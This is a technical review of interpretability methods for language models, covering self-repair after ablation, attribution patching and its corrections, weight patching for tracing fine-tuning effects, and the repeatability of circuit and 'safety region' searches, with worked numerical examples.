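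*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the top answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect also includes the changes that removing the layer causes in later layers. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

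Part of this came from later attention layers, which added more to the answer after the removal. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the leading answer and did so less once its support had shrunk. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, was the cause, but this model was trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on a logit that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the correct token's logit rose when they removed a head that supported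 it.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so this step divides by a smaller number and scales up everything left in the stream. This happens even if no other component changes its output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair is not a response to damage at all. A deletion compares only two states of the model, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that was opposing the answer all along. They found one or two neurons in each of four models that account for more than half of the model's true-or-false judgement of a statement. They then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal of the opposite statement). The contribution of a later neuron or direction r roughly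 followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. Then r contributes −2 at full signal and +1 with no signal. A researcher who deleted the signal would see r change from opposing the answer to supporting it, although r followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ well.

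The evidence is good that opposition exists before removal in these cases, but weaker that it fully explains self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier text. The suppression of copied words fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but backup heads' contribution also grew. Cutting only the direct input from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce that growth.

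To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads S:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u alone

On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone, a gradient method, did so 67% of the time, where 50% is chance. When Gong and colleagues replaced S with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the first score's figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads first. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant component. The method's drawback is that the researcher must already know S.

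### Attribution patching

Treat the margin as a function of one component's output a, with the rest of the clean run's input and computation fixed. Patching changes a to a′, and calculus gives the resulting margin as a series:

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a)·∇m(a) + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a)

Dropping the higher terms leaves the attribution-patching estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·∇m(a)

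The estimated effect is the gradient times the activation difference. A component's output is a list of numbers, so each entry in the difference is multiplied by the matching entry in the gradient, and the results are added. If the difference is (−1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the estimated effect is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Using a change in weights instead of the activation difference gives a similar estimate for tracing what training changed, which is part of the question of origin.

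For each pair of prompts, attribution patching takes one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activation differences and one backward pass to get all the gradients, however many components there are. For 100 pairs, that is 300 passes, whereas exactly patching each of Qwen3-4B's 1,188 heads and MLP blocks takes 118,800 patched runs. Exact patching is infeasible for smaller components such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues score each neuron separately at each token, which gives 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations for Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

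*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the estimate to edges, the connections between components. Each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so a later component v can be given the altered output of an earlier component u while all other components still read the clean one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of this change as the change in u's output times the gradient at v's input. This shows which later components u works through. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, these methods need an altered prompt that lines up with the clean one token by token, which limits the behaviours they can study.

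### When the gradient is nearly flat

The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at the rate it has in the clean run. Suppose m = 4·tanh(a), where tanh levels off at 1, and patching changes a from 3 to 0. The margin falls from 3.98 to 0, so the true effect is −3.98. At a = 3 the slope is only 0.039, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.12. The estimate is about 34 times too small because the curve is nearly flat at the clean value of a, a problem called saturation.

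In the reverse experiment, the estimate is too large instead of too small. Inserting a = 3 into an altered run with a = 0 raises the margin by 3.98, but the slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 3 = 12.

Integrated gradients solve the problem by averaging the slope along the whole path from a to a′:

effect = (a′ − a) × average of ∇m on the straight line from a to a′

For a smooth function this is exact, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. In the example the average slope is 1.327, and −3 × 1.327 = −3.98. A computer can only sample the path, but few samples are enough here. The slopes at a = 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.07, 0.23, 0.72, 1.95 and 3.66, and their average also gives −3.98. (The same kind of average is behind the scores for "knowledge neurons", which come up under storage.)

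In a full model, the exact result holds only if each component moves along its own path while the others stay clean, so every component needs its own set of gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a cheaper version for edges, EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the two prompts instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score of a component as

(a′ − a) · (1/s) Σ ∇m at the input z′ + (k/s)(z − z′), for k = 0, …, s − 1

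where z and z′ are the clean and altered embeddings and s is the number of steps. The model runs on each blend, and one backward pass per blend serves all components. All of them change together along this path, so EAP-IG avoids many flat spots but no longer equals the effect of patching one component. Its rankings can also vary between samples of prompts, which matters for repeatability.

Blending also lets researchers score components by KL divergence from the clean predictions. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every component and ordinary attribution patching cannot rank them.

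### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the scores were on average about twice the true effects. EAP still recovered the published circuits better than a slower method that patches edges one at a time on two of three tasks. Ranking edges usefully apparently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects, although the published circuits were found by hand and are an imperfect standard.

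Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have large true effects but that attribution patching ranks low. One of the two causes they found for these low rankings is saturation in attention, which makes the gradient almost zero at the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing each query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

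The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the margin by 1.0 and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the two parts cancel and the estimate is zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In tests on Pythia-12B, this found missed neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. It helped less in averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

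Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to the network after the patched component. With δ = a′ − a, they write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, records how the gradient changes as the component's output changes. One might hope to estimate this from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. But the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

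Computing the term ½ δᵀHδ takes one additional backward pass. Zhang and Wang add it to the estimate as a second-order correction, and they also divide its absolute value by that of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the tanh example the term is −0.35 and the score is about 3, which is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The corrected estimate is still only −0.47, because a single correction assumes that the curvature stays constant. Splitting the path into five parts and correcting each gives −3.91.

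The table shows their errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John-and-Mary sentences | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary sentences | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary sentences | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
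| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on the John-and-Mary sentences except in Pythia-410M, where the change in activations is so large that a single step overshoots. On factual recall, errors of 32% to 64% remained in all five models even after five steps. Integrated gradients with ten steps per head did no better in the three models where Zhang and Wang could feasibly run it. That method should converge on the exact value, so either ten steps are too few or something other than smooth curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

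The reliability score flags most bad estimates, but also many acceptable ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. In total, it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two thirds of those had acceptable estimates.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. They therefore patch a small representative sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to every estimate they do not check. For example, if the sampled effects exceed their estimates by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, every unchecked estimate rises by 0.02. They use the remaining budget for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

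With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this shift lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Shifting by the median error of the largest components instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so measurements on earlier prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, but on John-and-Mary sentences in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to their method of choosing the earlier measurements, which favoured components with large estimates.

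### Learned interventions that exceed the whole

Researchers also patch only part of an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the model's internal state and replaces only the part of the state that lies along it. The direction is trained so that this replacement makes the model give the altered prompt's answer. Replacing this part often changes the output more than replacing the entire state, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

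Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that most of the excess comes from the training objective. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the margin. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state has the effect w·Δ, and swapping only the part along d has the effect (w·d)(d·Δ). In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207, and swapping along the direction at right angles to it gives −0.207. The parts add up to the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has a negative effect.

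The learned direction gets its extra effect by moving the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of prompt does not affect. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole swap has no effect, but the halfway direction still gives 0.5. The model does respond to the learned intervention, but the response includes a change that switching between the two prompts would not produce.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this first on the state just before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Across fourteen models, DAS with its usual objective reached a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. Starting from the same initial directions, they then changed only the objective, to match the effect of changing the prompt, and the median result was within 3% of that effect.

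They repeated the comparison in six smaller models. The usual DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places where changing the prompt could have an effect. More than half of the total excess disappeared when they held the model's attention patterns fixed, which suggests that much of it came from changing where later heads attend. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a swap at a second place in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the prompt. Studies that use learned directions to localise a behaviour should therefore also report the effect of the whole-state swap at the same place, because a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence that the model uses that place.

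### Screening with gradients, measuring with patches

A gradient ranking is good enough for a first search over heads or neurons if exact patching follows. Patching will expose components that the gradient wrongly ranks high, but it will miss any ranked too low for anyone to check. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching found 95% of the 20 heads in GPT-2 with the largest effects on the John-and-Mary sentences. One head that ranked seventh by exact patching ranked 27th by gradient, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that gradient screening followed by exact checks recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, with or without their correction.

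Researchers should therefore run exact patching on more components than they expect to report. To check the rest, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of them and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that the ranking could have missed.

There is little reason to use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a whole layer's output. The replacement is a large change, for which a straight-line estimate may be poor, and a model has few enough layers to patch each one directly. Patching all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B on 100 pairs of prompts takes 3,600 patched runs. Kramár and colleagues also recommend ordinary patching for layers, though they did not test how much worse the gradient estimate would be.

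Exact patching is also needed for any claim about the size or sign of an effect, such as that one head matters twice as much as another. Factual recall needs particular care because errors remain there even after correction. If removing the top components changes the margin much less than their direct effects predict, the researcher should suspect backup components and repeat the search with the top components removed.

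## Origin: which weight changes in training produced the behaviour

A component can have a large effect on a behaviour even if fine-tuning didn't change its weights. Suppose an early component multiplies its input by u and a later one multiplies the result by v, so that an input of 1 gives a margin of u·v. The base model has u = 0 and v = 2, so its margin is 0. Fine-tuning changes only u, raising it to 3, which makes the margin 6. Removing the later component's output from the fine-tuned model reduces the margin to 0, and inserting that output into the base model raises the margin to 6. The later component accounts for the entire behaviour in both tests, yet its weights are the same in both models. It is a relay, which passes on or amplifies a signal from elsewhere, and the early component is the source.

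Exchanging weights instead of activations distinguishes them. Copying u = 3 into the base model raises the margin to 6, while copying v does not change the margin.

### Weight patching step by step

Weight patching applies this test to real models. It copies one component's weights from a specialised model into its base model and measures how much of the behaviour appears. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study instruction following, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas.

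A preference margin suits these tasks poorly, because a reply in capitals involves a choice at almost every token. Sun and colleagues therefore measure success inside the model:

1. Run the specialised model on prompts that contain the instruction and on the same prompts without it. At a fixed token position, subtract the second residual stream from the first and average over prompts. This gives one direction per layer.
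2. Add each layer's direction to the base model's activations as it writes, and keep the direction that restores most of the behaviour.
3. Let F be the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the chosen direction.
4. On a prompt with the instruction, compute the gap G = F(specialised) − F(base).
5. Copy one component's weights into the base model, run the same prompt again, and compute the score

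E = [F(patched) − F(base)] / G

averaged over prompts. If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the specialised model and 0.3 after the copy, the component's score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Its weights alone close a fifth of the gap.

Copying a neuron transfers every weight that belongs to it, but copying an attention head transfers only its query and output weights, because heads often share key and value weights. This gives neurons an advantage in the comparison, since the effect measured for a head leaves out any changes training made to its keys or values.

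Testing every neuron this way takes one run per neuron and prompt, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order estimate:

E ≈ (1/G) · Σ Δw · ∂F/∂w

where Δw is the change that training made to a weight and the slopes come from the base model. Sensitivity uses only the slopes, and a comparison of checkpoints uses only the changes. A component scores high here if training moved its weights in a direction that raises F. Suppose a component has two weights that changed by 0.1 and −0.2, with slopes of 3 and 1.5. Both weights changed and F is sensitive to both, but the estimate is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

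Neither version accounts for changes whose effects depend on each other. In the two-component model, if training moves u from 1 to 2 and v from 1 to 3, the margin rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Copying u alone adds 1 and copying v alone adds 2, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.4. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both changes are present. If both weights had started at zero, copying either one alone would have done nothing, and both slopes would have been zero. In the original example, integrated gradients applied to the weights would assign 2 to u and 3 to v, which add up to the full 5.

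### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also used a form of activation patching, overwriting a component's output in the base model with its output from the specialised model on the same prompt. On the capital-letters task, this method tended to rank attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons high, while weight patching tended to rank neurons in shallow layers high. Few components ranked high by both methods.

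Removal and restoration tests support the view that the heads are relays. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the neurons that weight patching ranked highest did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Removing a fairly small set of these neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The important heads also attended far more to the instruction's tokens than the matching heads in the base model did, which is consistent with their being relays.

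F is unaffected by anything that happens after the layer where Sun and colleagues measure it. For later components, they instead used the KL divergence from the specialised model's predictions, and found that late neurons had large effects in both the removal and restoration tests. The instruction signal therefore seems to start in the shallow neurons, but fine-tuning also mattered in the late ones.

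As a further check, they traced which neurons' weight changes feed the top 20 heads. For the best-matching head, an average of 54% to 57% of the traced neurons were also found by weight patching, depending on the model. Averaged over all 20 heads, the figure was 34% to 37%. This is weaker support than the percentages suggest, because some agreement is built into the method. The tracing score also multiplies weight changes by gradients, and by the chain rule it is the part of the first-order score that passes through the chosen head.

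Copying many components at once is a more direct test. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, this recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following performance, and recovered more when they selected the components by weight patching than by activation patching. They also merged separately specialised models, giving each model's weight changes more influence in the components where it scored higher. Merging a code model and an instruction model this way reached 54.0% on IFEval, against 40.3% for a plain average of the two. But the instruction model alone scored 35.5%, so the gain can't come just from preserving what that model had learned, and it is weak evidence of where the learning was.

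The gradient estimate makes neuron-level searches practical. The table compares it with exact weight patching, averaged over six tasks, on three consumer graphics cards.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Time for heads, exact / estimated | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for neurons, exact / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 385 s / 4 s | 80.1% | 25 hours / 6 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 1,100 s / 5 s | 53.3% | 135 hours / 5 s |
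| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 3,097 s / 16 s | 49.0% | 491 hours / 28 s |

An overlap of 49% is far above chance among hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the estimated list still omits about half of the true top 1,000. For heads, there is little reason to rely on the estimate, since exact patching takes less than an hour even for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Copied weights can also fail to reproduce a behaviour for reasons unrelated to which weight changes produced it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes an earlier method that switches between original and fine-tuned weights by component and token position to find where fine-tuning had put new facts. In one of the two routes by which models recalled a fact, the important weights at the last token were in the MLP blocks and the attention output matrix, along with attention at that token and at the first name. But the mixed models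 sometimes gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the". No training run produced that mixture of weights, so the copied weights may fail only because they are incompatible with the rest of the model.

### Large weight changes with little effect

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's and looking for the largest differences would take much less compute, because it requires no runs. But even the ranking by size depends on how size is defined. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined the update that turned a general model into a medical one. The attention matrices stood out when it measured changes relative to the original weights, while the MLP matrices accounted for a large share of the total squared change.

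In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to whether it produced a behaviour. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. One copy's programs had to pass only tests with small inputs, while another's also had to pass tests with larger inputs. The first copy wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and the second wrote more that gave wrong answers.

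The squared difference between the two sets of weights was almost evenly spread over layers 2 to 63 of the 64 (numbered from 0). Zheng and colleagues then built hybrids with some layers from each copy. Exchanging the first 16 or the last 16 layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six, although those 32 layers hold nearly half of the squared difference. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 reproduced the entire shift in behaviour. Exchanging only layers 24 to 31 reproduced about half of the shift, although they hold only about an eighth of the squared difference. All the hybrids solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so the exchanges changed the balance between the two kinds of failure without breaking the model.

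Training can also change weights by a similar amount with almost no effect on predictions. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained selected subsets of parameters and compared them with random subsets. The random parameters moved about as far as the selected ones, but training them left the model's 25 most likely tokens nearly unchanged. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, while the predictions readable from the residual stream changed most in the later layers. A search for the layers where activations changed most would therefore have pointed to the later layers instead of the lower ones.

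Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a related mismatch in four models fine-tuned for sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the highest edge-attribution scores. Neither measure identifies the weight changes that produced the behaviour. A layer's attention can change because its input changed, and a layer can score highly because it passes on information as it did before fine-tuning.

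### Copying a span of layers into another model

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the size of weight changes with another guide to where training altered a model. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each containing a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained for reasoning. They measured how similar the activations at each place in a model are to those at every other place, and summarised each layer's pattern of similarities as one coordinate. How far a layer's coordinate moved between the base and reasoning models was almost unrelated to how much its weights changed (median rank correlation −0.014).

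In each reasoning model, the span of neighbouring layers with the largest movement made up 15% to 35% of the network. Copying that span's weights into the instruction-tuned version raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on 87 mathematics problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets from the AIME competition. Copying equally wide spans that did not overlap with that first span lowered accuracy on average. Spans chosen by the largest relative weight change did worse than those chosen by movement in all 18 combinations of model and test.

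This is good evidence against choosing layers by the size of their weight change, but less direct evidence of which changes produced the behaviour. The recipient was an instruction-tuned model rather than the base model, so each copy also overwrote the changes instruction tuning had made in those layers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 1.9 points instead of rising.

Exchanging layers between two models is more informative when done in both directions, because one result may not predict the other. Copying layers 13 to 18 of a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the gap between the models. Replacing those layers in the medical model with the parent's left accuracy about the same (73.0% before and 73.8% after, a difference within the margin of error). The layers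 were therefore enough to transfer much of the skill, but not necessary for it. Training may have written overlapping knowledge into other layers, or those layers may compensate for the replacement.

### Training only some of the layers

Another kind of experiment trains only part of the model and checks whether the behaviour still appears. If it does, changing that part is enough to produce the behaviour, but unrestricted training may have produced it by changing other weights. In the two-component model with u = v = 1, raising either weight to 6 raises the margin to 6, so reaching that margin by training only v does not show that unrestricted training would have reached it by changing v.

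Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that attention weights changed most in the final layers. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the change grew from about 0.05 in early layers to over 0.10 in the last. But LoRA matrices worked best in the middle layers. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems with matrices only in the second fifth of its layers, against 28% with matrices in every layer. The smallest model scored 13.5% with matrices only in the last fifth, against 19% with matrices in every layer.

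Zhao and colleagues suggest that new knowledge is mostly in the middle layers. They swapped layers between base and fine-tuned models, but the results hardly support this, since the example effects they give are accuracy changes of 0.001 to 0.003. The LoRA results are better evidence about where to put trainable weights than about where the earlier fine-tuning had its effect.

The best place to train also depends on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA matrices in the early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, or in all of them. They tested whether the model learned the material, applied it to new cases, and avoided using it where it did not apply.

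- **New words for familiar concepts:** Early layers reached 97.2% on learning, close to the 99.7% for all layers, and held back more often (68.0% against 39.7%). But they were 44 points worse on new cases.
- **New facts:** Late layers were the best single region, with 63.1% on new cases against 20.4% for early layers. Training all layers gave 82.0%.
- **Rules about when to act:** Late layers learned the action slightly better than middle layers, by 5.1 points, but middle layers were 21.6 points better at holding back when the rule did not apply.

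These patterns largely held when the restricted regions had as much total capacity as the full set. Several also recurred in other model families. For example, late layers were better than early ones at applying new facts in all five models tested. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in the results (34%) than the kind of learning did (25%). Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against treating the regions as separate modules. The rule-learning result supports this warning, because a researcher would choose late layers if they measured only whether the model learned the action, but middle layers if they measured restraint.

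### One pair, one measure, one size of component

A weight-patching score describes the difference between two particular models. If pre-training built a component that the behaviour needs and fine-tuning left it unchanged, that component scores zero. It could count as a source if an earlier checkpoint were used as the base. The specialised model usually differs from its base in other ways too, and only the prompts and the success measure make the score specific to one behaviour.

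The measure requires a sufficiently reliable direction, which Sun and colleagues found for only six IFEval tasks, and it can't score weights in layers after the one where the direction is read. For a behaviour with two short answers, such as choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a researcher can use the preference margin instead of F, so that components in every layer can receive a score.

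The size of the component matters because changes that work together may have no effect separately. A block of eight layers can account for half of a behavioural shift even if no single neuron in it has a measurable effect. The shallow neurons that Sun and colleagues found therefore do not conflict with the middle layers that Zheng and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models, behaviours and measures, and one exchanged single neurons while the other exchanged whole blocks.

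## Specificity and repeatability: whether the same parts are found again

A search for important components always returns a ranking, even if no part of the model is dedicated to the behaviour. The ranking is repeatable if the search finds the same components with new prompts for the same behaviour or with other reasonable settings. It is specific if those components matter more for the chosen behaviour than for others. Neither property implies the other. For example, a search that always returned the largest MLP blocks would be perfectly repeatable, but those blocks might matter just as much for grammar or arithmetic.

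### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of repeatability is overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index. It is the number of components that every search selected, divided by the number that at least one search selected. Suppose two searches each select 100 neurons, and 60 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 140 different neurons, so the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43.

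Two random lists of 100 neurons, each drawn from the same 10,000, would share about one neuron, because each neuron on the first list has a 1% chance of being on the second. The overlap, meaning the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, would be 1/199, or about 0.5%. For random lists of k components out of N, it is roughly k/(2N − k), so longer lists overlap more by chance. The overlap is about 5% when each list holds a tenth of the components and 33% when each holds half.

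Unequal lengths also limit the overlap. If one list has 10 entries and the other has 40, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if the longer list contains every entry in the shorter one.

### Weights associated with safe responses

Several research groups have reported "safety regions", sets of weights that they link to a model's refusal of harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three criteria for such a region. Changing it should change how the model responds to harmful requests, the model's other abilities should not depend on it, and different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly tested the first two, so they tested the third with four published methods and ten datasets.

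The first method selects individual weights by one of two scores. SNIP multiplies a weight by its gradient. Wanda multiplies the weight's magnitude by the size of the input it receives, |w|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over the dataset. A weight of −0.5 whose input has size 4 scores 2. Wanda needs no backward pass, but it doesn't measure how the weight affects the answer.

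Li and colleagues also ran each method on ordinary, harmless instructions and removed the parts that ranked high on those instructions. The table gives the overlap before and after this removal. The ranges cover three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, lists of the top 1% to 9% of weights.

| Method | Parts selected | Overlap of ten searches | Overlap without generally useful parts |
|---|---|---|---|
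| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries in added LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Most of these figures are far above chance. The probability that a given weight is on all of ten random 1% lists is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so a model with 7 billion weights would almost certainly have no such weight. An overlap of 0.29 across ten searches can also occur when any two of the lists agree closely. Suppose each search selects 100 weights, 80 of which are the same every time, while the other 20 appear on no other list. The overlap is then 80/(80 + 200) = 0.29, although any two lists share 80% of their entries. If the remaining weights recur on most of the lists instead, the weights common to all ten could make up as little as a third of each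 list.

However, random selection is a weak baseline here because both SNIP and Wanda scores include the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Large weights therefore tend to rank high whatever the requests are about. This may be why the Wanda lists, which don't depend on gradients, agree more than the SNIP lists.

The drop in overlap in the last column is evidence against specificity. The parts on which the searches agree are more often generally useful than the other parts, so the exclusion removes a larger fraction of them.

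The overlap also depends on how similar the datasets are. Nine of the ten came from one collection. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap (excluding generally useful parts) by only 3.3%. When Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the dataset from the original SafeNeuron work last, the overlap fell by 23.7%, so the earlier small drop was weak evidence that the overlap had settled. In a separate test where each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda lists overlapped more when the topics were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77.

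The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects a run of consecutive layers. In all ten datasets, activations for harmful and harmless requests began to diverge in similar middle layers. But Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the procedure that sets the exact boundaries, and their own version gave different boundaries for different datasets.

Chance can't explain the agreement, so the searches are responding to something real in the models, but no method found a region that stayed the same whatever data was used. Li and colleagues suggest that the region may have a vague boundary, that the relevant parts may change with the request, or that other parts may compensate for them. A mix of broadly important weights and others that depend on the dataset would also explain the figures.

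### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit found by a search as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it varies. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the full search on each. Across three small models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average. The average overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

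Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing a connection often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. But even small errors can change which connections are selected, because any connection with a score close to the cut-off can move in or out of the list.

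Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters on completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. They changed how EAP-IG combined scores (from a sum to a median) and what it used to replace the original activations. The two resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three of the 35 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.086. Their different sizes limited the overlap to 0.36, and the further drop came from selecting different connections. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

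On the John-and-Mary sentences, one overlap was even lower, at 0.071. This is weaker evidence because every circuit in the comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and it is less surprising that poor circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

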